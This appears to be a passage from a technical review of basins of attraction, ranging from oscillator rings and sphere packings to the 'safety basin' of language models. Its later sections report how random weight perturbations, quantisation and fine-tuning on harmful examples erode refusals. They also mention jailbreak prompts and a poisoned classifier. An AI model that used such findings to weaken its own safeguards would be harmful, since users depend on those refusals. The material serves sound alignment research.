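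But the winding number can change afterwards. In the ring of 83, its standard deviation falls from about 2.6 at the start to about 1.6 at the end. Groisman and colleagues showed, however, that a gap narrower than a quarter turn stays narrower than a quarter turn, and argued that all the gaps become that narrow within a time proportional to $\log n$. After that the winding number is fixed. By then, each oscillator has had time to influence only those near it on the ring. In their simulations of 1,280 oscillators, those more than six places apart were practically uncorrelated. The final winding number is therefore still a sum of many nearly independent contributions, so its distribution is still close to a bell curve.

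Part of that argument was not rigorous. *The Tentacles Landscape* (Groisman, 2026) gives a full proof for a modified pull, replacing the sine with any odd function $f$ that keeps increasing up to half a turn, such as a pull proportional to the gap. With this change, the winding number never changes.

To see why, consider what would have to happen for it to change. Some gap would have to widen to half a turn and come out on the other side. Suppose $\eta_i$ is the first gap to reach $\pi$. At that moment it changes at the rate

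$$\dot\eta_i = f(\eta_{i+1}) - 2f(\pi) + f(\eta_{i-1}).$$

Because $f$ is largest at $\pi$, neither neighbouring term can exceed $f(\pi)$, so the rate is at most zero and the gap cannot grow past $\pi$. The only possible exception is a ring in which every gap equals $\pi$, but that is an unstable equilibrium that no other state reaches in finite time. The argument fails for the sine because the pull weakens beyond a quarter turn, so the neighbours can pull harder than the widest gap does.

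For each winding number, the ring can also come to rest in only one state, the twisted state with equal gaps. So the basin of $q$ consists of the starting states with winding number $q$, apart from a set of zero volume. Adding up the gaps therefore shows which attractor the ring will reach, without a simulation, and questions about the basin become questions about sums of random numbers.

### Three lengths and a share

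The volume follows at once. Measured in full turns, each gap is uniform between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and has variance $1/12$. The winding number therefore has variance of about $n/12$, and for large $n$ the share of the space in basin $q$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6}{\pi n}}\; e^{-6q^2/n}.$$

A perturbation can flip the state by widening just one gap between neighbours to half a turn. From synchrony, the smallest such perturbation turns two neighbours a quarter turn each in opposite directions and leaves the others alone. Its length is $\sqrt{2(\pi/2)^2} = \pi/\sqrt2$. In a twisted state the gaps are already partly open, which multiplies the length by $1 - 2|q|/n$.

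A push in a random direction is spread over all the oscillators. If its length is $\lambda$, a typical gap changes by about $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$. The ring leaves the basin when the most affected of its $n$ gaps reaches $\pi$, and the largest of $n$ normally distributed numbers is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations from the mean. Setting $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}\,\sqrt{2\log n} = \pi$ gives the typical exit distance:

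$$\lambda \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log n}}.$$

Finally, a random state differs from the attractor by an angle between 0 and $\pi$ at each oscillator. The mean square of this angle is $\pi^2/3$, so most of the basin lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{\pi^2 n/3} \approx 1.81\sqrt n$. Zhang and Strogatz found the same constant numerically, after dividing distances by $\sqrt n$.

| Basin of synchrony ($q=0$) | Formula | $n = 500$ | $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
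|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest flipping push | $\pi/\sqrt2$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Typical exit distance | $(\pi/2)\sqrt{n/\log n}$ | 14 | 423 |
| Distance to the bulk of the basin | $1.81\sqrt n$ | 41 | 1,814 |
| Share of the space | $\sqrt{6/(\pi n)}$ | 6.2% | 0.14% |

As the ring grows, the smallest push that causes a flip stays the same, the typical exit distance grows thirtyfold, and the basin's share of the space falls by a factor of 45. Whether the larger ring counts as more or less robust therefore depends on which measure one reports. The exit distances are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of large $n$. Using the median of the largest gap instead of the limit gives about 15.5 for 500 oscillators and 448 for a million.

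The trend also depends on the unit of length. Dividing a push's length by $\sqrt n$ gives its size per oscillator. By that measure, as the ring grows, the typical exit distance falls from 0.63 to 0.42 radians and the smallest flipping push falls from 0.1 to 0.002. So the larger ring tolerates random pushes that are longer in total but smaller per oscillator.

With 500 oscillators, random testing has almost no chance of finding the weak direction, much as in the weights of language models. Fewer than one in $10^{22}$ random pushes of length 5 would flip the ring, but a well-aimed push less than half as long always flips it.

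The tentacles show up along a straight line from synchrony to a random state. No oscillator moves more than half a turn, yet Groisman proves that the line crosses about $n/4$ basin boundaries, or 125 for $n=500$. Each crossing changes the winding number by one, up or down. Most of these changes cancel, so the winding number usually ends within six or seven of its starting value. Groisman also proves that almost every infinitely long ray enters every basin infinitely often, but notes that this alone is not evidence of tentacles. Phases are angles, so a long ray keeps wrapping around the space, and it would also enter both regions infinitely often if the space were simply cut in half.

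Most of the basin's volume is also very close to an edge. In a random state of the 500-oscillator ring, the widest gap is typically within 0.006 radians of half a turn, and a push of length 0.004 is enough to change the winding number. From the attractor, the shortest such push is 500 times longer. A ring that lands in a tentacle after a large push will return if left undisturbed, but until its gaps have narrowed, a tiny second push can send it to a different attractor.

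### Swarmalators, whose basins end at the head

Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026), in *Rare but stable*, looked for tentacles in a different system, a group of swarmalators. These are oscillators that also move, and their positions and phases influence each other. Researchers use them to model tree frogs, sperm cells and robot swarms. In this version, the swarmalators move around a circle, and each one interacts with all the others instead of only with its neighbours.

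The model has many stable patterns that earlier studies had missed, including twisted states and states in which the swarmalators gather in $m$ clusters. None of a million random starts reached any of them, so by the measure of global volume they have no robustness. Yet they survive moderate disturbances. When Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues added random noise to every position and phase, a twisted state with winding number $q$ kept its pattern up to a noise level of about $0.46/\sqrt{q^2+1}$ radians. For $q=2$ that is about 12 degrees per coordinate, however many swarmalators there are.

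They then increased the noise until the starting state was effectively random. On a nearest-neighbour ring, which they ran for comparison, the chance of return levelled off above zero, as Zhang and Strogatz had found. For the swarmalators, it dropped to zero and stayed there. They also gave a small second kick to the ring states that would otherwise have returned from far away, and about half ended at a different winding number, as one would expect of states in a thin tentacle.

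Their explanation is that tentacles need local interactions. On the ring, a distant state can evolve into a twisted state through small rearrangements between neighbours, which interleave the basins. When everything interacts with everything else, there are no neighbourhoods to rearrange. The result does not contradict the counting argument, which only shows that the basins can't all be compact. Here a few very common outcomes take up nearly all of the space, and the hidden patterns occupy small islands within it.

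Most of these patterns are not attractors in the strict sense. After a kick, the swarmalators drift back in a few directions, but in most directions nothing pushes them back, so they stay where the kick left them. A pattern counts as having survived if its preservation score stays above about 0.9. The measured region is therefore closer to a region of similar behaviour than to a basin of attraction.

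### What might not carry over

Groisman's formulas depend on the winding number, which the dynamics conserves. The exact distances remain unproved even for the original ring with its sine pull, and he lists this as an open problem. He expects many systems without a winding number to have tentacles too, but the evidence is numerical.

The smooth edges of the ring's basins are also a special feature. Yan, Ozawa and colleagues (2026), in *Basin Metamorphosis in Coupled Phase Oscillators*, added a constant angle $\alpha$ to every pull in a ring of 80 oscillators. As $\alpha$ rose towards a quarter turn, the basin boundaries became fractal and finally looked riddled. On two-dimensional slices, their dimension rose from about 1, that of an ordinary curve, to nearly 2, that of the slice itself. The ring also took much longer to settle, so a simulation that stopped too early would record the wrong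 winding number. The distribution of final winding numbers still kept its bell shape. As with the driven pendulum, the basins' shares can still be measured when individual outcomes are practically unpredictable.

It would also be wrong to conclude from the ring that local measurements never reveal a basin's volume. Rossi, Mihara and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-delays shape multistability and basin sizes in Kuramoto networks*, estimate volumes for rings with longer-range connections and delays from a single matrix that describes the network. Each twisted state has a number $\gamma_q$, the real part of one of the matrix's eigenvalues, which also determines how stable the state is against tiny disturbances. Its estimated share of the space is

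$$\frac{\gamma_q^{\,n}}{\sum_{p} \gamma_p^{\,n}},$$

where the sum runs over all the stable twisted states. Compared with 20,000 random starts per network, the error reached about 13% at worst, and the formula ranked the basins correctly. For the plain nearest-neighbour ring, $\gamma_q = 2\cos(2\pi q/n)$, and its $n$th power is close to a bell curve in $q$. With 83 oscillators, the standard deviation of that curve is 1.45, not far from the 1.6 implied by the counts of Zhang and Strogatz. What misled Delabays and colleagues was thus the assumption of a cube, not the use of local information as such. However, Rossi and colleagues still needed random sampling to find out where their formula works, and at some connection ranges the ring also settled into states that the formula leaves out.

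In other rings, local and global measures move in opposite directions. Zhang, Skardal and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper but smaller*, added three-way interactions to a ring of 83 oscillators. The share of twisted states that were stable rose from under 30% to over 80%, and small disturbances of those states died out faster. But their basins shrank until random starts almost never reached them, because disordered patterns had taken over most of the space. Tuning this system by its response to small disturbances would therefore have made synchrony much harder to regain after a large one.

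All of these volumes are fractions of a bounded space. Each phase lies between 0 and $2\pi$, so we can choose states of the ring uniformly at random and measure the fraction that lead to synchrony. A language model's weights can take any value, and there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded space. The smallest perturbation that flips the model's values and the typical exit distance still make sense for weights, but a volume can be defined only after choosing a perturbation distribution.

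## Volumes too small to hit by chance: sphere packings and trained networks

Choosing a perturbation distribution gives a region of weight space a definite volume, but that volume may be far too small to find by random sampling. If a region occupies one part in $10^{30}$ of the space, a million random draws will almost certainly all miss it. Physicists who study tightly packed spheres ran into this problem years ago and solved it by starting inside the region and working outwards. A simpler version of this method works for trained neural networks.

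### Why random points miss

*When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (Casiulis and Martiniani, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a cube whose coordinates all run from −1 to 1, inside the smallest ball that contains it. The cube fills 64% of the ball in two dimensions, about one part in 300 million in 30 dimensions, and about $10^{-156}$ in 500 dimensions. In 30 dimensions, sampling a hundred million random points gave an estimated volume of essentially zero.

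A smaller ball doesn't help, because nearly all of the cube's volume is in the corners, outside any ball that fits inside it. The largest such ball has radius 1, but a typical point of a $d$-dimensional cube lies about $\sqrt{d/3}$ from the centre, which is 3.2 in 30 dimensions.

One way around this is to estimate many moderate ratios instead of one tiny one. Suppose a region is $10^{30}$ times as large as a ball inside it whose volume we know, and between the two we place a series of nested regions, each ten times as large as the one before. If we could draw 10,000 independent points from each region, about a tenth would fall in the next smaller one, which gives each ratio to within 3%. Multiplying the thirty ratios gives the full volume to within about 16%, using only 300,000 points. But drawing these points is difficult because we don't know the region's shape.

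### Random walks that stay in the basin

Soft spheres squeezed into a box until they overlap push one another away, because each overlap raises the energy. They move until they jam, when no small movement lowers the energy any further. The jammed packing is an attractor, and its basin contains all the arrangements that reach it by moving downhill in energy. The ball in a valley fits this system well, except that the valley has three dimensions for every sphere.

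Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2015), in *Turning intractable counting into sampling*, measured such basins to count packings. The basins fill the available space without gaps, so the number of packings is the total volume divided by the average basin volume. This number can reach $10^{250}$, in which case an average basin occupies $10^{-250}$ of the space.

Their method starts a random walk at the packing itself, $x_0$. Each step proposes a small random move and accepts it only if the new arrangement still leads to the same packing. An imaginary spring of stiffness $k$ also pulls the walker back towards $x_0$. For a basin $B$, define the weighted volume

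$$v_k = \int_B e^{-\frac{1}{2}k|x-x_0|^2}\,dx.$$

Without a spring, $k=0$ and $v_0$ is the volume we want. With a very stiff spring, the walker stays so close to $x_0$ that it never meets the edge of the basin, and $v_k$ is a standard integral equal to $(2\pi/k)^{n/2}$ in $n$ dimensions. To get from one to the other, differentiate the logarithm:

$$\frac{d\ln v_k}{dk} = -\frac{1}{2}\left\langle |x-x_0|^2\right\rangle_k.$$

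The angle brackets stand for the walker's average squared distance from $x_0$ at stiffness $k$, which the simulation records directly. Adding up these slopes from a stiff spring $k_{\max}$ down to no spring gives

$$\ln v_0 = \frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{2\pi}{k_{\max}} + \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{k_{\max}}\left\langle |x-x_0|^2\right\rangle_k dk.$$

This is *thermodynamic integration*, which physicists also use to calculate the free energy of crystals. It never requires a random point to hit the basin from outside.

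Walkers on weak springs can still get stuck. In the cube, a walker that wanders into one of the $2^d$ corners may take an extremely long time to come back out and find another. Casiulis and Martiniani therefore run many walkers at once with different springs and let them swap positions, which can move a walker from deep in a corner to near the centre. With this and a more efficient way of combining the walks, they measured the cube's volume to within 10% in up to 500 dimensions, using about as many points as had failed in 30 dimensions.

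The walks also show where the volume lies. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) mapped the 93-dimensional basins of 32-sphere packings in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*. Each basin had a round core, within which points in every direction from the center belonged to the basin. For disordered packings, most of the volume lay much farther out, at distances where only about one random point in $10^{30}$ belonged to the basin.

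The test at each step takes a lot of computation. An arrangement's position doesn't show which packing it will reach, so the program has to run a full energy minimisation. In Groisman's ring of oscillators, by contrast, adding up the gaps is enough. Casiulis and Martiniani say a single step typically takes hundreds of energy calculations. The 2015 study needed 10 to 300 hours per basin and about ten million processor hours in total, for packings of at most 128 spheres.

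### When the test picks the wrong basin

To save time, most studies of packings replaced steepest descent with faster optimisers. Two popular choices are FIRE, which gives the system some momentum, and L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the landscape and takes longer steps. Both reliably reach a minimum, but not necessarily the one whose steepest-descent basin contains the starting point. *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms* pointed out in 2013 that the basins of such algorithms can interpenetrate, unlike those of steepest descent.

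Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, followed the steepest path with an accurate equation solver, tightening its tolerance until the destinations stopped changing, and compared these destinations with the optimisers'. For soft disks in two dimensions, the optimisers' accuracy fell exponentially with the number of disks. The optimisers practically never chose the right basin above about 64 disks. On a slice through the landscape of 128 disks, neither optimiser labelled any of the 640,000 starting points correctly.

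Earlier researchers had concluded that the basins were fractal because the optimisers broke them into scattered fragments. The accurate solver produced boundaries that were close to smooth curves.

The errors also biased the volumes, unlike the driven pendulum's rounding errors, which mostly cancelled because they sent about as many runs into each basin as out of it. Both optimisers overestimated the volumes of the basins that Suryadevara and colleagues measured, and the discrepancy grew with the number of disks. The researchers suggest that momentum carries FIRE over ridges, so it assigns distant points from other basins to the one being measured. Since the basins fill a fixed space, the optimisers must underestimate the volumes of other basins. The researchers had picked their basins by drawing random points, which favours large ones, so the optimisers probably make large basins look larger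 and small ones smaller.

The optimisers were accurate close to a minimum but became inaccurate just beyond the round core, where most of the volume is. Suryadevara and colleagues therefore question how reliable earlier results on basin shapes are, including those of the 2016 study, which Martiniani also co-wrote. The figure of one in $10^{30}$ may need revising, but the accurate solver also found that basins thin out exponentially with distance.

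Accurately measuring one set of volumes for 128 disks took weeks on a full computing node, because the walks need around a million steps and each step needs its own minimisation. A study of language models faces the same risk of measuring the wrong region if it uses a fast but unreliable classifier to decide whether an altered model still behaves as before. Taking more samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

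Sometimes the test is random, as it would be for a model that picks its words partly by chance. Frenkel, Schrenk and Martiniani (2016), in *Monte Carlo sampling for stochastic weight functions*, showed that the volume can still be defined. If $P(x)$ is the probability that a run from $x$ passes the test, the volume is $\int P(x)\,dx$, so a point that passes 30% of the time counts as 0.3 of a point. In their simplest version, the walker accepts a move if a single run of the test at the new point succeeds, and over time it visits points in proportion to $P(x)$. This becomes slow where $P(x)$ is small, so they also developed a version that tests a cloud of nearby points at each step. They checked it on simple shapes in up to 20 dimensions.

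### A star-shaped region around trained weights

Training a neural network is like letting a sphere packing settle. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, treat the loss (a measure of the network's errors on its training data) as the energy and the weights as the coordinates. Even small networks have many minima. In one of their examples, a network with three hidden units had 162, and one with six had 19,045.

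A basin of attraction in this sense would be the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given minimum, so testing whether a point belongs to it would mean training a network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead measure how much of weight space behaves like a given trained network. Their test takes less computation because it only has to run the altered network on a fixed set of inputs and compare its outputs with the original's.

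They measure the difference in behaviour by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if two networks assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as the probabilities differ more. They average it over the inputs and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The region contains every set of weights that one can reach from the trained ones in a straight line without exceeding this limit, so it is *star-shaped*.

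For a star-shaped region, it is enough to know the distance $r(u)$ to the edge in every direction $u$. Scherlis and Belrose find it by binary search. They change the weights by some amount in a random direction, go farther if the behaviour stays within the limit and turn back if it doesn't, and repeat until they have located the edge. A narrow cone of directions that reaches out to $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. Averaging over all directions gives

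$$V = V_{\text{ball}}\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[r(u)^n\right],$$

where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions.

This volume can be infinite. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the result. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the bell curve used to draw the network's random starting weights. The *local volume* is then the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the region and behave like the trained network.

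A star-shaped region leaves out any part of the full region that lies beyond a gap. Groisman proved that tentacles hold nearly all of a basin's volume in a large ring of oscillators, so the omission would be serious there. Measuring local volume can't show whether networks have similar outlying regions. For robustness, leaving them out may even be useful, since a change that passes through different behaviour to reach them has arguably already caused a flip.

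### Why a few long directions carry the volume

Averaging $r^n$ is correct in principle, but in practice it gives results that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. An ellipse shows how this happens. If its half-axes are 10 and 1, its area is $10\pi$, so the average of $r^2$ over all directions is 10. But at 45 degrees to the axes, $r^2$ is only about 2, and half of all directions give less than that. The 11% of directions within 10 degrees of the long axis contain two thirds of the area.

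With two dimensions, a few hundred random directions are enough to correct this. Now take an ellipsoid in 100 dimensions with ten half-axes of length 10 and ninety of length 1. Its volume is the product of the half-axes, $10^{10}$, times that of the unit ball. If $R_i$ are the half-axes, the distance to the edge satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}.$$

In a random direction each $u_i^2$ is about $1/100$, so the sum is close to $0.9 + 0.001 = 0.901$. That makes $r$ about 1.05 and $r^{100}$ about 180, whereas the right answer is $10^{10}$. Averaging a thousand directions typically raises the estimate to around 10,000, which is a million times too small. Nearly all of the volume lies in directions where the ten long axes account for more than four fifths of the squared length, and fewer than one in $10^{26}$ random directions meet that condition.

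Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by *preconditioning*, a change of coordinates that makes the region rounder. For example, shrinking the ellipse's long axis by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ and stretching its short axis by the same factor turns it into a circle of radius $\sqrt{10}$ with the same area. A single measurement in any direction then gives the correct area.

In the original coordinates, this amounts to sampling long directions more often and then correcting for it, a technique called *importance sampling*. If $P$ is the matrix that stretches the directions, the method draws a random unit vector $u$, computes $v = Pu$, and measures the radius $r$ along $v$. Dividing $r^n$ by $|v|^n$ removes the bias from the uneven sampling.

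The long directions of a real network are not known in advance, so the method relies on finding weights to which the network's behaviour is insensitive. For large networks, it uses the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the training program already stores. A small average suggests that the weight can move far without much effect. On a small digit-reading network with 4,810 weights, this worked about as well as calculating each weight's curvature. Surprisingly, the full matrix of curvatures, which also describes how weights interact, was hardly better than plain random directions.

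Even the improved estimate is, with high probability, a lower bound. It can't be negative, and its average over all possible samples equals the true volume. The probability that it is a hundred orders of magnitude too large is therefore at most $10^{-100}$, because a higher probability would by itself push the average above the true volume. There is no similar limit on underestimates. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore compare preconditioners by checking which gives the largest volume, but they don't know how far even the best estimate falls short. They suggest thermodynamic integration, the physicists' method, as a slower check that might supply a reference value.

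### Measurements on three networks

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing a network with like behaviour at

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^8}},$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. They tested the behaviour on 20 texts with 10,926 tokens in total. The exponent is hard to interpret on its own. It comes to nearly twelve zeros per weight, and it depends both on the size of the region and on how far the trained weights lie from the centre of the bell curve. A region of the same size counts for less if it lies farther out.

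The volume also depends on the limit set on the KL divergence. If the divergence grows with the square of the distance, a limit $c$ gives a radius proportional to $\sqrt{c}$ and a volume proportional to $c^{n/2}$. The measurements on Pythia roughly followed this rule. Tightening the limit tenfold would shrink the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude, so two local volumes are comparable only at the same limit.

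The exponent in this rule is related to the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of a network's complexity. The coefficient describes how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted increase in loss approaches zero, while local volume is the size of a region at a chosen limit on that increase. The coefficient can't exceed $n/2$, and in practice researchers find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suspect they found $n/2$ because they used KL divergence instead of loss, or because the bell curve cuts off flat directions.

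Pythia's local volume dropped quickly early in training and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had expected a decline, because a network that has learned more takes more information to specify and so should be harder to hit at random.

They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images while it learned its ordinary training images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended up with the smaller volume, with or without preconditioning. It had the larger volume for much of the training, but the order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around the time that the loss on the separate images diverged strongly from the loss on ordinary new images. The finished networks differed in volume even when measured on clean training images, on which they behaved alike.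 This supports a link between small volumes and poor generalisation, though the comparison involves only one type of network.

### From like behaviour to values

Local volume measures how much of weight space behaves alike over a dataset, so its relevance to values depends on the dataset. Twenty ordinary texts may contain nothing that a model should refuse. The average can also hide a flip. An average of 0.01 nats over 10,926 tokens allows ten tokens to change by 10 nats each, an extreme change, if the rest stay the same, and the first few tokens of a reply often decide whether a model refuses. Testing on harmful requests, as scores based on refusals do, would tie the measure more closely to values, but an average over requests could still hide a few that flip.

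A falling volume during training doesn't mean that a model's values are becoming fragile either, because learning French or chemistry should also shrink the volume. To use local volume as evidence about values, researchers would have to separate the effect of safety training from the effect of everything else the model learned.

Even with a perfect dataset and an exact estimate, the volume would be a poor guide to how small a change could cause a flip. In the 100-dimensional ellipsoid, lengthening the ten long axes from 10 to 100 multiplies the volume by ten billion, but the smallest push that reaches the edge still has length 1, and the typical exit distance stays at about 1.05. The extra volume lies in directions that random noise almost never takes and that an attacker has no reason to choose.

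## Random changes to a model's weights: the safety basin

Local volume measures how far a network's weights can move before its answers to a fixed set of texts change. Peng and colleagues had earlier studied a similar question for refusals alone. They moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and counted how many harmful requests each altered model complied with. The models kept refusing up to a certain distance, and just beyond it refusals disappeared. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance the *safety basin*.

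### A walk along a random line

The method starts by drawing a random number for every weight, which gives a direction $d$. A language model consists of many layers, and one can often enlarge the weights of one layer and shrink those of the next without changing what the network computes, so a change of fixed length means little. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale the direction within each layer $i$ to the length of that layer's own weights $\theta_i$:

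$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|.$$

The altered model has the weights $\theta + \alpha\hat d$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each layer's weight vector has moved by a tenth of its length, and negative values of $\alpha$ move it in the opposite direction. Peng and colleagues took 20 steps between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. At each step, they gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests, and recorded the percentage $c(\alpha)$ it complied with. They turned off random sampling, so each model had only one possible answer to each request.

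The four models were LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B v0.2, and Vicuna-7B v1.5, a fine-tuned LLaMA2. In all four, compliance stayed near its original level and then rose abruptly. Ability changed more gradually. LLaMA2's scores on exam questions in algebra, history and foreign policy showed no comparable drop along the same kind of line. Its algebra score had a peak at $\alpha = 0.2$, and its foreign policy score was slightly higher at $\alpha = 0.15$ than at the original weights.

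Some of LLaMA2's answers show that safety and capability can fail separately. At $\alpha = -0.25$, it fluently began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses and still solved a simple word problem. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it refused to write the tutorial but replied that the word problem was unclear. At both ends of the line, it produced only gibberish.

The shape does not depend on the keyword search for refusals. Peng and colleagues found it again when they used another language model as the judge, and when they used a different set of requests. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 than for the 7-billion-weight version.

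However, the step may not always appear. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added three levels of random noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Compliance rose from 13% to 16%, 22% and 28%, while average accuracy on eleven ability tests fell from 68% to 65%, 62% and 60%. Neither curve has a step. The two experiments are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues gave all weights noise of the same absolute size and used different requests, and their noise may have been too small to reach the edge of the basin.

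They also tested rounding the weights to 4 bits, which developers do in practice to save memory. Rounding reduced the model's ability slightly less than the weakest noise did, but raised compliance more, to 23%. A test with random noise can therefore understate the damage from an ordinary change that reduces ability by about the same amount.

### Nothing pulls the weights back

A perturbed model that still refuses has not recovered from the change, because its weights stay altered. Its behaviour can also vary within the safety basin. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B, the phrasing of its replies varied considerably, but every reply was still safe. Altered weights are sometimes safer than the originals. Peng and colleagues found slightly altered versions of an older Vicuna, v1.3, that refused more often than the original when they removed its *system prompt*,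 the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages.

Small changes to the weights can also make a model refuse prompts it previously complied with. Peng and colleagues tested six prompts that earlier researchers had written to defeat LLaMA2, four of which worked on the unaltered model. Some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted the prompts much better. Six prompts is a small sample, but the result suggests that such prompts depend on the model's exact weights. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by optimising a prompt against several perturbed versions at once.

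Further training moves the weights, so one could count it as the dynamics. If an aligned model has an attractor under training, it may well be the behaviour that alignment was meant to replace. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, build on research suggesting that fine-tuning draws a model back towards its behaviour before alignment. They fine-tuned two models on different fifths of Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Both models ended up closest to their pretrained versions after training on the examples that required the largest changes to the weights.

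### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues condense the curve into a single number, VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". It is the average safety margin over the sampled models:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[\,100 - c(\alpha)\;\middle|\;c(\alpha) < 100\,\right].$$

A model that refuses every request at every sampled point scores 100. In practice, they average over three random directions.

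The condition after the bar leaves out any point where the model complies with every request, so a model that refuses more requests can get a lower score. Suppose a model refuses all 80 requests at each point in the inner half of the range and none in the outer half. Taken literally, the formula ignores the outer half and gives a score of 100. If the model instead refuses one request at each outer point, those points count, with a margin of 1.25 each, and the score drops to about 51.

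With the condition, the score is also a poor measure of the basin's width. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and leave width to future measures, although Bach and colleagues later describe it as a measure of the basin's volume. The score gives every distance along the line equal weight, so it isn't a volume in the usual sense. In seven billion dimensions, nearly all of the volume within $\alpha = 0.5$ lies very close to $\alpha = 0.5$, so a score weighted by volume would measure little except gibberish. VISAGE is closer to a measure of the typical distance at which a model leaves the basin, though averaging makes it less precise.

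The limit of 0.5 is also rather high. Peng and colleagues chose it because models are completely broken beyond it, but LLaMA2's text already deteriorates beyond about 0.4, in the outer fifth of the range. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so the keyword search counts it as compliance, and the score in that part of the range measures whether the model can still write.

Averaging over three random directions appears to be enough, even with billions of dimensions. When Peng and colleagues tried eight directions on LLaMA2, the average of three was already close to the final value. This is plausible because random directions in a high-dimensional space tend to give similar results, as they did in the ring of oscillators. But Peng and colleagues give Vicuna v1.5 a score of 73.3 in one comparison and 77.4 in another, apparently under the same default prompt, so a four-point difference between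 models may not be meaningful.

Testing each model on a sample of 80 requests also introduces error. If a model would comply with half of all such requests, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points. Testing more perturbed models doesn't remove this error, because they all get the same 80 requests.

### The same weights under another prompt

Peng and colleagues also measured how much VISAGE depends on the system prompt. They compared each model's default prompt with no prompt, a role-play prompt that demands absolute obedience, and LLaMA2's default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content.

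| VISAGE score | Default prompt | No prompt | Role-play prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | has none | 81.1 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Removing the prompt lowered Mistral v0.1's VISAGE score by 53 points, while the default scores of all the models lie within 12 points of one another. Mistral v0.2 scores above Vicuna v1.5 when both have their default prompts, but well below it when neither has a prompt. A VISAGE score therefore describes the weights and the prompt together. For open models, the score without a prompt is more relevant, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out.

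LLaMA2's prompt lowered the scores of Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3, although Peng and colleagues conclude from their results that it consistently makes models safer.

### Does the score predict the effect of fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues propose using VISAGE to predict how well a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning, whatever the training data. To test this, they trained LLaMA2 and Vicuna v1.5 on small sets of harmful examples and then gave each model all 520 requests.

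| Model | VISAGE | Compliance before training | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

LLaMA2 did a little better each time, as its score predicts. But with only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time. The four-point gap after ten examples has a sampling error of about two points, before accounting for differences between training runs. Both models had also lost nearly all their refusals, so LLaMA2's higher score made little practical difference.

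The compliance rate before training ranks these two models in the same order as VISAGE and takes far less work to measure. Testing whether VISAGE is worth the extra work requires models on which the two measures disagree. Among the four original models, they disagree only about the order of the top two. LLaMA3 has a higher VISAGE score than LLaMA2, but it complied with two of the 520 requests and LLaMA2 with one. Peng and colleagues did not include LLaMA3 in their fine-tuning test.

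In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both Llama 2 and Llama 3 on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from a news classification task. Afterwards, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 73.6% of harmful requests, and Llama 2 to 17.6%. This contradicts the VISAGE ranking only if one uses Llama 3's score of 90.4, which Peng and colleagues measured with LLaMA2's prompt. Without a prompt, Llama 3 scores 81.1, below Llama 2's default score, which would predict the right order. Either way, a difference of four or five points in VISAGE score did not predict the 56-point difference in unsafe answers.

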